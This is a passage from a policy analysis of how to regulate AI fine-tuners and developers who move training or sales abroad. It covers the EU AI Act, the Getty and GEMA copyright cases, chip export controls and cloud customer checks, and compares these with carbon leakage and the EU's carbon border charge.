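The other half of the proposal links regulation to liability. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that every "new provider" under the AI Act should also be a "new manufacturer" under the directive, so that a firm needs only one assessment to know its position under both.

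They argue that the directive borrows its definition of a substantial modification from product safety law, and that for AI the relevant safety law is the AI Act. But the Act defines the term only for high-risk systems, so they have to extend it to general-purpose models by analogy. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether fine-tuners become providers in this way. Matching the directive to the Act is sensible policy, but a fine-tuner that the Commission doesn't regard as a provider shouldn't assume that a court would not hold it responsible.

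They would also replace the choice between full provider duties and none. Firms that make substantial changes would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change, while firms that make minor changes would only analyse the consequences internally and keep records.

### Liability for reconfiguring a model

Both approaches depend on finding a point at which a modified model becomes a new one. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) objects to the assumption behind much existing liability law that fine-tuning is just another way of using a model. Zhang argues that a fine-tuner reconfigures the model's capabilities, which changes what it will do, what risks it poses and which settings it suits, so responsibility should depend on who controls those changes. The table applies the five elements of the proposal to Tuner's refusal job.

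| Element | What it could mean for Tuner |
|---|---|
| Control as the basis for attributing responsibility | Tuner answers for what it could control, including the 1,000 examples |
| A duty of care that lasts throughout fine-tuning and adapts as the work proceeds | Tuner checks the data beforehand and the model during and after training |
| Separate liability for data | Tuner can be liable for its choice of training examples in particular |
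| An objective standard for foreseeing new capabilities | A court asks what a competent fine-tuner should have foreseen, whatever Tuner actually expected |
| Compulsory disclosure of risks and keeping of records | App learns that the refusals are gone, and investigators can later see how that happened |

The objective standard is the most useful of these because a firm can't escape liability by avoiding tests and then claiming ignorance. It would also apply to the language job if that training accidentally weakened the model's safeguards, which can happen even with harmless fine-tuning data. None of the five elements depends on how much compute the firm used.

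Zhang identifies four typical risks of fine-tuning: biases that compound, capabilities that spill over, models that don't fit the setting where people use them, and liability that is split among firms. In Zhang's view, the EU has begun to move towards the proposal through its doctrine of substantial modification, while China's rules on generative AI provide a foundation but no specific way to attribute responsibility to fine-tuners. The proposal helps courts more than regulators, because regulators still have to decide before any harm occurs which of the many thousands of fine-tuners to supervise.

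### Regulate the fine-tuner, the base developer or neither

Williams and colleagues set out three options for that decision, which a government can combine.

A government can put duties on fine-tuners directly, such as registering, updating the model's documentation, testing it, restoring safeguards and reporting incidents. This lets a regulator act against the firm that created the risk. Similarly, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate and has to show how the change affects the whole aircraft. However, aviation regulators distinguish minor changes from major ones, and they deal with far fewer firms than modify AI models.

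The second option is to make base developers guard against foreseeable modifications. They could test how fine-tuning changes the model, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning through their APIs, or block any run above, say, 10% of the original compute unless it passes extra checks. They could also leave a safety margin for later changes. These duties would fall on a few well-resourced firms, some of which already do much of this. But many of these measures are impractical once the weights are released, and developers might respond by forbidding useful modifications. Williams and colleagues also point out that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

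Choosing a safety margin is also technically difficult, because a developer needs to know how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change its model. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that establishes such a limit, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

The third option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, the law of civil wrongs, applies to fine-tuners. This lets courts deal with risks that no legislator predicted and spares careful firms much of the paperwork. But small firms may ignore guidance, and injured people often can't get the evidence to show which developer was careless. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability after the event, on its own, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for governing the most advanced AI. Neither guidance nor tort law would let a regulator stop Tuner from releasing the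 model without refusals.

### Choosing which fine-tuners to regulate

A government that regulates fine-tuners needs a way to exempt most of them. Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't cover too many firms. They list 15 candidates, and none meets all four conditions. They identify ways to get around the first five criteria in the table. The other workarounds are inferences from how each criterion works.

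| A fine-tuner has duties only if... | Main weakness | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The modification costs more than a set amount | Misses cheap removal of safeguards | Stop just below the limit |
| It uses more than a set amount of compute | Misses cheap removal of safeguards | Stop just below, or restructure the training to use less |
| It uses more than a set amount of data | Misses small but harmful datasets | Stop just below the limit |
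| It is of a listed type, such as fine-tuning | Ignores the extent of the change | Use a technique that isn't listed |
| The firm releases the model in a listed way | Misses risky models released in other ways | Release it another way |
| The data concerns a listed danger, such as biological weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary biology | Describe the data as general science |
| The firm is above a certain size | Size is a poor guide to risk | Use a small separate company |
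| The firm controls the weights | Misses fine-tuning through an API | Fine-tune through an API |
| The modified model is much more capable | Nobody can test it until it exists | Choose tests that hide the improvement |
| The modified model costs much more to run | Relevant only to some techniques | Choose a technique that adds no running cost |
| The original model took more than a set amount of compute | Ignores the modification | Start from a model just below the limit |
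| The original model has more than a set number of parameters | Ignores the modification | Start from a smaller distilled model |
| The improvement equals a set amount of extra training compute | Hard to measure and interpret | Choose a test that shows little improvement |
| The original developer permits large modifications | Includes firms that make only minor ones | Pick a developer with strict terms and ignore them |
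| The original developer lacks controls on modification | May seem unfair to open models | Pick a developer with weak controls that exist mainly on paper |

A compute limit low enough to cover fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would also cover practically everyone who fine-tunes a model. A rule based on changes to safety features would easily cover the removal of refusals, but it could miss a large increase in capability that left those features unchanged.

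Williams and colleagues therefore combine several criteria. They recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance now, require regulated base developers to plan for modifications, and watch for harm from modified models before putting duties on fine-tuners. If those duties become necessary, they would apply only to firms that fine-tune an already regulated model. The firm would also need to have intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or have other reason to think the risk might now be unacceptable. A warning from the base developer, a large gain in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute could each be such a reason. The firm would then have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable or that the firm has dealt with it.

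Tuner would come under this test in the EU for both jobs, since Base's model is already regulated there. The refusal job would count because Tuner altered the safeguards on purpose, and the language job because of the compute it used. Williams and colleagues suggest starting at perhaps 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. If that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 10^24, and Tuner used almost five times as much for the language job. Tuner could probably satisfy the regulator by showing that the safeguards still work in the new languages. In California, where Base's model is below the threshold, Tuner would have no duties for either job.

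One flaw in the test is the word "knowingly". A firm that accidentally damages the safeguards while fine-tuning, and never checks them, can truthfully say it didn't know. Unless another warning sign is present, that firm has no duties, while a firm that checks its model and finds a problem does, which gives firms a reason not to check. Using the objective standard from Zhang's proposal, or requiring a short safety test after any fine-tuning of a regulated model, would remove that incentive.

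The main objection to regulating fine-tuners is the burden on small firms. The fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on a start-up than on Google, so some start-ups would never enter the market and others would ignore the rules and hope nobody noticed. Williams and colleagues also fear that demanding detailed safety arguments from too many firms would lower their quality, because there are not enough experts to write and check them. They found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. The scarcity of cases supports their advice to wait before imposing heavy duties.

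Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use a simpler version of the procedure, with documentation templates, but would not reduce those firms' liability. This is better than exempting small firms, because a one-person company can remove a model's refusals for about a dollar in compute, and the resulting model would be just as dangerous as if Google had made it.

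## Can firms escape the rules by moving work abroad?

Deciding which firm should answer for a model achieves little if regulators can't reach that firm. Base, the hypothetical developer, trained its model in a country without AI rules, and other developers could do the same. They may then avoid laws that apply to an act in a particular place, such as copying a photograph, but not laws that apply to anyone who sells in a country, wherever they did the work.

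### What a firm can move

A developer can move its training, its legal seat (the country where the company is registered or has its head office), the servers that run the finished model, or its sales.

| What moves | What the firm can escape | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rules on acts during training, such as copyright law on copying, and shortages caused by chip export controls | Duties tied to selling the model |
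| Legal seat | Duties that bind only local companies and, in practice, many inspections and fines | Duties tied to selling the model |
| Hosting | Rules that apply only if a copy of the model enters the country | Duties tied to offering a service there |
| Sales | Duties tied to the market the firm leaves | Rules in the places where it trains and still sells |

The surest way for a firm to escape a market's rules is to stop selling there, but that is usually also the most expensive way. Moving its legal seat abroad changes a firm's legal duties less than it changes how easily regulators can enforce them. A regulator can order a foreign company's product off the market, but it can't easily search an office in another country or collect a fine from a company with no local assets. The EU tries to reduce this problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before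 they put a general-purpose model on the market there, although some open-source models are exempt.

### The EU rule on models supplied from abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer might hope to avoid this by dealing only with customers elsewhere and letting them sell to Europeans. The European Commission deals with that in its guidelines, in four steps:

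1. If a developer supplies its model to a customer in the EU, whether by download, through an API or on a physical disk, the model is on the EU market and the developer is its provider.
2. If the developer first supplies the model to a customer outside the EU, and that customer builds it into a product for sale in the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market once the product is.
3. The developer is normally the provider in this case too, even if it has never dealt with anyone in Europe.
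4. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including inside other firms' products, the firm that built the product and sells it there becomes the provider of the model.

Base supplies its model to Tuner, Tuner trains it further, and App sells the result in the EU. The Commission describes a chain of two firms, so its description doesn't fit this case exactly. But Tuner stayed below the one-third limit, so it isn't the provider of a new model, and Base is probably the provider. If so, Base has the same duties for systemic-risk models as if it had sold the model in the EU itself.

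Suppose Base's licence excludes the EU. Under step 4, App becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model it did not train. It takes on all of a provider's duties, including keeping the model secure and documenting training it never saw. If App reaches the model through Tuner's API, it doesn't even hold the weights it is supposed to protect. Tuner passed the model on despite Base's terms and might be a better choice of provider, but the guidelines assign that role to the integrator.

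App may be far too small for any of this. The Commission's rule on excluded models makes no exception for small integrators, and it doesn't pass the duties back to Base. App can ask Base to lift the exclusion, switch to another model or stay off the market. If it sells the product anyway, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model or impose a fine that App may be unable to pay. In effect, Europe bans the import of a model that no capable firm will answer for. This protects Europeans if the Commission notices the product, but it doesn't get anyone to test the model. (Whether App must also compensate an injured customer is a separate question of liability.)

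Developers already write such exclusions, some more thorough than others. Meta does not license the Llama 3.2 models that handle images to companies based in the EU, but it allows people there to use products that contain the models. That probably falls short of the Commission's test, which requires the developer to rule out such products too. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU altogether, along with the UK and South Korea. It is unclear whether excluding the EU in a licence is enough when people there can still download the weights.

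The exception is reasonable when a customer ignores the developer's wishes. But a developer that gives its weights away has no European sales to lose, and the exception lets it pass its duties to any downstream firm that fails to read the licence. The Commission could limit this by requiring a developer that relies on an exclusion to enforce it, at least by blocking downloads from the EU.

### Models that never leave the company

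A developer could also choose not to sell its most capable model anywhere and use it only for its own work, such as writing software or training the next model. The Commission still counts a model as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The second condition would probably cover a bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to decide on loans to Europeans.

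In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies against assuming that the Act doesn't cover a model kept in-house. The question became a practical one with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Andrš quotes OpenAI's report on the break-in, which found that a research model used only inside OpenAI had "the broadest confirmed role". Andrš adds that the question matters most if AI systems start building their successors, since much of that work would happen inside the developer.

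The argument for covering such models is strongest when a product depends on them. If an internal model writes most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans use, it seems fair to call that model "essential". The argument is weaker for a model that the developer is only studying, because the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use, and a company that uses its own model hasn't obviously supplied it to anyone. A court would have to decide how far the Act's wording supports the Commission's reading.

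### Getty Images v Stability AI

When a copyright rule depends on where a model was trained, the location of the training can defeat a claim even against a firm based in the country. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in London, accusing it of copying millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train an image generator called Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim, which concerned the training, shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court therefore never decided whether such training would be lawful in Britain.

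Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing or distributing. The term can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip counted during the short time it held a copy. Training on the photographs changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but both sides agreed that the weights didn't store any of the photographs.

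Getty's barrister argued that people could otherwise get round copyright by infringing abroad and importing the results. The judge replied that Parliament can't have meant to cover a model that isn't a copy. This second claim therefore failed because of that, regardless of where Stability trained the model. Her reasoning would apply equally to a rival's model trained in any other country.

The judge also made findings about hosting, in case she was wrong about the law. Downloading the weights to a computer in the UK would count as importing them, and there may have been millions of downloads. Using Stability's own online service would not, because the model stayed on servers abroad and no copy reached the user. So a developer would have been safer under this part of copyright law keeping its weights on foreign servers than releasing them.

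Moving the training abroad didn't protect Stability from trade mark claims, which depended on activity in the UK. Some of the images its model generated carried Getty's watermark, and the judge found some infringement.

The ruling on infringing copies may be overturned. In a follow-up judgment in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge let Getty appeal on the point, which she called novel and important. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, previewed the Court of Appeal hearing. The judge dismissed the training claim but insisted that her order state that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on it.

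### A German court looks at American training

A Munich court reached a very different result on 31 July 2026. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, had sued Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, partly by applying American copyright law to what Suno had done in the United States.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that this was a surprise because a court usually hears claims against a foreign company only about infringements in its own country, and applies its own country's law. But a German statute lets one court hear all of a collecting society's claims against the same infringer. The Munich judges used it to hear the American claims, spent 31 pages on US law and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some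 copying without a licence.

A Munich court ordered Suno to stop copying six musical works for training in the United States, storing them in its model, and offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, a law firm's commentary, calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability.

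The result is less general than that description suggests. Getty is a commercial picture agency, so even in Germany it couldn't have used a privilege reserved for collecting societies. The Munich court is also a court of first instance. The two courts disagreed about more than jurisdiction, since the German court found the songs inside the model and the English court had to assume that Stable Diffusion held no photographs. If other courts find that models contain copies of their training material, the place of training will matter less, because the copies will be present wherever the model is.

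### Copyright policy under the AI Act

The AI Act takes a third approach. Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, this applies wherever the copying took place. A developer can't avoid the requirement by moving its servers, because the policy is a condition of selling the finished model in Europe, not an attempt to make copying in California illegal under European law.

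This would only partly close the gap that defeated Getty. Getty still couldn't claim damages under the Act merely because a provider's policy was poor, though it could complain and the Commission could investigate. A recital can guide a court's reading of a law but doesn't create duties by itself, so a developer could argue that EU copyright law has never governed copying outside the EU and that its policy therefore needn't cover such copying. The rule also works badly with the exclusion in step 4, because if App becomes the provider of Base's model, it needs a copyright policy for training that finished before App knew of the model.

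### Training across many sites

A country's rules on training rest on the assumption that training happens in a particular place. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, describes several ways to spread training across sites. In data parallelism, each site trains a full copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Developers can also split the model itself, so that each site trains some parts or handles one stage of the calculation. In federated learning, the data stays at its source, such as a hospital or a phone, and only updates to the model are sent elsewhere.

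A developer can't avoid the EU's compute threshold by spreading training across countries, because the EU adds up the compute wherever the chips are. Spreading the work could help with copyright, though. A developer could keep disputed photographs on servers in a country that allows training on them, and send only changes in the weights to its other sites. Under the High Court's reasoning in Getty's case, those changes wouldn't be copies of the photographs.

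Training a model across borders has practical obstacles. Delays between distant sites slow training, large datasets are expensive to transfer, and privacy law may require data such as medical records to stay where they are. Schmid and colleagues think the size of the largest models increasingly makes distributed training necessary, but they base this on technical literature and don't count how many developers train across borders.

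### Would AI computing move to avoid a cost?

The same study examines whether the EU's carbon price could push AI computing abroad. EU power plants must buy allowances for their emissions, which raises the price of electricity, and data centres use a lot of it. Schmid and colleagues estimate the most computing that could move at short notice by taking the smaller of the amount that is technically able to move and the spare capacity elsewhere.

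For 2024 they put AI's worldwide electricity use at 43 terawatt-hours (TWh), half for training and half for running models. They assume that 60% of training and 40% of use could move, and that 20% of capacity stands idle:

able to move = (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 43 = 21.5 TWh

spare capacity = 0.2 × 43 = 8.6 TWh

The limit is therefore 8.6 TWh, a fifth of the total. For 2028 they expect 304 TWh of use and a limit of 60.8 TWh, again set by spare capacity. (They give 138.3 TWh as the amount able to move in 2028, but their own assumptions produce about 120. They seem to have swapped the percentages for training and use. The limit stays the same either way.)

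Schmid and colleagues expect much less to move than these figures show could move, and they conclude that the carbon price probably causes only moderate movement. They roughly estimate that the rise in carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 added about €220 million to the roughly €2 billion that data centres in Germany spent on electricity in 2022. The same electricity would have cost about €750 million in the US. Companies could therefore have saved more than five times as much by moving to the US for its cheaper electricity as the carbon price rise cost them, yet many stayed. Electricity is at most a third of the total cost of a data centre, and the owners face little competition, so they can pass some of the increase on to customers.

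The percentages in this estimate are assumptions. Schmid and colleagues found no measurements of how flexible AI computing is and no earlier study of data centres moving because of carbon prices, so they relied on interviews, economic theory and evidence from other industries. Their result is also weak evidence about safety rules. A firm can avoid German electricity prices by moving its data centre out of Germany, but a developer that moves its chips out of the EU still has duties under the AI Act if it keeps selling there. Most AI computing was already in the US and China, so most developers wouldn't have to move anything to train outside Europe.

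### Renting restricted chips abroad

The clearest evidence that training can move abroad comes from Chinese companies. American export controls limit sales of the best AI chips to China, but for years they did much less to restrict Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

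These reports show that big developers will move a training run abroad when staying at home means worse chips, though they describe particular arrangements and don't establish what share of Chinese training takes place abroad. A safety rule imposes a different burden, mostly staff time, testing and delay, and there is no comparable record of a developer moving its training to avoid one.

The US government has struggled to respond. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have limited chip exports to most countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department instead warned exporters that they may need a licence if they know that a foreign cloud company will use the chips to train models for companies headquartered in China, and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.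 The House of Representatives went further in January 2026 and passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department control remote access to chips as well as their export.

The May 2025 warning applies according to where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it just by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. But whether it applies also depends on what the exporter knows, and the exporter may know only the name of a cloud company in Malaysia.

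### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies are better placed to find out, because they usually deal with the customer directly. Governments could require them to verify customers' identities, as banks do, and to report very large training runs.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, ensure that foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on an order from January 2021.

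Such checks would work best against a customer that rents everything from one company. Base's training run would need about 10 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed:

1.8 × 10^25 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 1.01 × 10^7 chip-hours

That is about 4,200 chips for 100 days, which any cloud company would notice. But if Base divided the work equally among five cloud companies, each would supply only 840 chips and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the reporting threshold were 10^25 FLOP, none would have to report the run, although together they would have supplied nearly twice that amount. The difficulty of training across distant sites gives some protection, but less as the methods improve. A better solution is for cloud companies to report large customers to a regulator that can add up the totals.

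Shell companies and resellers are a harder problem because a cloud company that deals with one may never learn who the real customer is. Developers similarly lost track of the Chinese companies that allegedly reached their models through "transfer stations". American rules also don't automatically bind a cloud company in Malaysia. The US could make customer checks a condition of selling the company chips, which would work as long as it has no good alternative to American chips.

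### Do lax rules attract firms, or do strict rules spread?

Governments know that companies can move, and this affects the rules they write. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) analyses the problem as a choice between two risks. If countries' rules differ, companies can look for the most convenient ones, which is called regulatory arbitrage. But a company that sells in many countries also has to satisfy many sets of rules, which is called fragmentation. Companies may accept some fragmentation so that they can make governments compete for them. Governments, in turn, use AI, privacy and copyright law to help their own industries.

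Lancieri expects these pressures to encourage agreements among "clubs" of countries with similar interests. A club would leave developers fewer places to go and fewer sets of rules to follow. But the countries that gain most from lax rules have the least reason to join, and Lancieri thinks the high stakes will also push governments towards isolationism. These predictions draw on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, but Lancieri doesn't measure how often AI companies change countries.

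The legal scholar Anu Bradford has argued that strict rules can spread to other countries instead of driving work there. In what she calls the "Brussels effect", companies adopt EU rules worldwide because Europe is too large a market to leave and running two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rule everywhere. European privacy law is a familiar example.

Some EU rules on AI should affect what developers sell elsewhere more than others do. A developer is unlikely to train a second large model just for Europe, so a rule about training data may well affect the one model it sells everywhere. Rules about labels, filters or features should have less effect abroad, because these can easily differ between countries. Licences can differ too, as Meta's and Tencent's have. Rules that require tests for dangerous capabilities are probably closer to rules about training data, because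 a developer that has tested a model for the EU has the results for every other country too.

The available evidence partly supports both views. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. American developers have since had to answer the Commission's questions about incidents that began outside Europe. To test the Brussels effect, researchers would have to measure whether the companies that signed now treat customers in Brazil or India any differently, which this evidence doesn't show.

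Regulators of a large market have power over developers that want to sell there, but much less over those willing to give up those sales. Climate policymakers faced a similar limit with steel and cement, and the EU responded with a charge on imports based on the carbon emitted in making them.

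## What has climate policy learned about leakage?

The EU's charge on imports is meant to stop carbon leakage, in which a climate policy at home raises emissions abroad. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so a rise abroad cancels part of the cut at home. The leakage rate measures how much:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad caused by the policy / cut in emissions at home

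If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and causes a rise of 15 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 15% and global emissions fall by 85 tonnes. At 100% the policy doesn't reduce global emissions at all, and above 100% it increases them.

It is hard to tell whether a climate policy caused production to move. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* explains that production also moves when demand grows elsewhere or energy prices change. A German steel mill that closes the year after a tax rise might have closed anyway. And if the mill that replaces it runs on clean power, most of the emissions do not move with the jobs.

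### How emissions move abroad

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes in which a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The EU has run one since 2005. If European steelmakers have to buy permits, their prices rise and some customers buy foreign steel instead. This loss of competitiveness gets most of the political attention. A steelmaker may also keep its old mill running and build the next one abroad, which affects emissions only years later.

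Leakage also happens, less obviously, through fuel prices. When Europe burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and people elsewhere burn more. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, thinks this is unlikely to raise total emissions, because the extra demand pushes the price back up. The spread of clean technology reduces leakage and can even make the leakage rate negative. If the cost of permits leads a European company to develop a cleaner furnace and Indian mills adopt it, emissions fall in both places.

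Emissions can also move within a country. Chen and colleagues cite two modelling studies in which exempting firms below a threshold shifts production towards those firms, which pollute more. Compute thresholds for AI could have a similar effect.

### What the models forecast

Most leakage rates come from economic models that compare a future with the policy to one without it. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 such studies. Without a charge on imports, the forecasts typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With a charge, they ranged from −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. Part of that difference comes from other assumptions in the models. Holding those constant, Branger and Quirion estimate that the charge lowers the leakage rate by 6 percentage points.

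The newer review by Chen and colleagues found an even wider range in 25 modelling studies, from −8% to 90%. The mean was 27%, but they call it illustrative and warn against applying it to other schemes. Some of the models cover only the energy sector or a single heavy industry, and models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower. Some cover a single American state, which can easily import electricity from its neighbours. One model estimated leakage from California's scheme at 45%.

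A higher carbon price made almost no difference to the forecast leakage rate. The number of countries taking part mattered much more. Covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered the forecast rate by nearly 5 percentage points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

### What happened under the EU's scheme

Studies of actual trade and company records found much less leakage, at least at first. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of it in trade flows. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them regulated by the EU scheme. Multinationals should find it easiest to move production because they already have sites in several countries, but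 the study found no sign that they had moved emissions out of Europe.

Later studies are less reassuring. *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi) used newer trade data and found some leakage. *Carbon leakage to developing countries* (Kanzig, Marenz and Olbert) found that European multinationals shifted some operations abroad when their exposure to carbon taxes rose.

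In the most detailed of these studies, *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025) used customs records to compare where French manufacturers bought materials that the EU scheme covers, such as steel, with where they bought materials it doesn't cover. They estimate that the scheme raised the non-EU share of the average manufacturer's imports of covered materials from 29.7% to 34% by 2019. This is a share of one country's imports, not a leakage rate. The effect became statistically significant only in 2013, which helps explain why Naegele and Zaklan, whose data ended in 2011, found no effect.

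Chen and colleagues pooled the studies of past effects and found no significant effect on international trade in goods or on transfers of emissions within companies. They did find a significant effect on investment, based on only four studies. Companies covered by a carbon market, in China as well as Europe, were more likely to invest in places without one.

### Why forecasts and observations differ

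For years, the EU protected its heavy industry by giving it most of its emissions permits free, and permits were cheap. Forecasts of leakage often assume a stricter policy. Pirlot therefore warns that the lack of evidence doesn't prove leakage is a myth, since past policies may just have been too weak to cause it.

The two methods also measure different things. A model can include the effect of Europe's policy on the world price of coal, which can't be seen in any company's records. But many models assume capital can't move between countries, so they leave out the relocated investment that researchers have observed. Real data also reflect recessions, exchange rates and everything else that happened in the same years.

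Low carbon prices can't be the whole explanation. China's pilot schemes charged an average of about $5 a tonne, yet studies found that investment had moved within a few years.

The EU evidence suggests that leakage was small while industry had generous protection, and that it grew as the scheme became stricter. Companies and governments have an interest in exaggerating leakage, and courts have sometimes asked them for proof. In 2018, the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected the Dutch government's argument that deeper cuts at home could push emissions abroad, because the government had not substantiated the risk.

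### Free permits, rebates and common rules

The oldest remedy for leakage is to give firms free emissions permits. A steelmaker that gets most of its permits free has less reason to leave, and it can still profit by cutting emissions and selling the permits it doesn't need. But its customers pay little of the cost of carbon, so they have little reason to use less steel or buy a cleaner material. Resources for the Future adds that too much protection for existing plants makes it harder for new low-carbon producers to compete.

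A government can instead charge for all emissions and give companies a rebate for each tonne of steel they make. A clean mill then gets the same rebate per tonne as a dirty one and pays less for permits. The drawback is that the rebate subsidises steel production. In Chen and colleagues' review, rebates lowered forecast leakage by about 6.5 percentage points and border charges lowered it by about 8, though the figure for rebates rests on few estimates and isn't statistically significant.

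Common rules address leakage more directly. If two countries share a binding cap, a factory that moves between them can't raise their combined emissions. Pirlot shows that a worldwide cap would have the same effect even if countries had different targets and policies under it. But the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, sets no binding cap on global emissions.

### How the EU charges importers

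*A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the EU is gradually replacing free permits with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). The CBAM applies to steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers began to incur charges on 1 January 2026 and will buy certificates in 2027 to cover their 2026 imports.

EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, from a steel distributors' association, gives the formula, here with brackets added to make the order of the steps clear:

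charge = (embedded emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × certificate price − carbon price already paid abroad

Embedded emissions are those released in making the product. The benchmark and the factor account for the permits European producers still get free, so that importers don't pay more than their competitors. The factor is 97.5% in 2026 and, under the timetable the EU set in 2023, falls to zero by 2034. The certificate price follows prices at the EU's permit auctions, and was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*.

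Suppose a mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and the benchmark is 1.4. (Both figures are illustrative.) At the first-quarter price, the importer owes

(2 − 1.4 × 0.975) × €75.36 ≈ €47.85

for each tonne of steel. If the mill has already paid €10 per tonne of steel under a carbon price at home, the charge falls to €37.85. In November 2026, the European Commission set detailed rules for this deduction and explicitly included Turkey's trading system, as Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports.

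### When the emissions data are missing

An importer can use the mill's actual emissions only if someone has verified them. Otherwise it has to use a default value that the Commission sets for each product and country. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* describes a punitive mark-up on the defaults for steel, which rises from 10% in 2026 to 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The Commission phased in the mark-up partly because there may be too few verifiers in the early years, according to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*.

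The table shows how the charge on the same tonne of steel changes. It keeps the benchmark at 1.4 throughout, although the real rules use a different benchmark when default values apply.

| Case | Emissions counted, in tonnes | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Verified data | 2.0 | €47.85 |
| No data, with a default of 2.0 and a 10% mark-up | 2.2 | €62.93 |
| Verified data from a cleaner mill | 1.3 | Nothing |
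| Verified data once the factor reaches zero, at the same price | 2.0 | €150.72 |

The 10% mark-up raises the charge by almost a third, because the allowance for free permits stays the same. This gives most mills a reason to measure their emissions. But a mill that emits 3 tonnes is better off hiding that figure and letting its customer use the default of 2.2. The mark-up therefore must be large enough that even quite dirty producers would rather disclose their emissions.

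### Sending the cleanest goods to Europe

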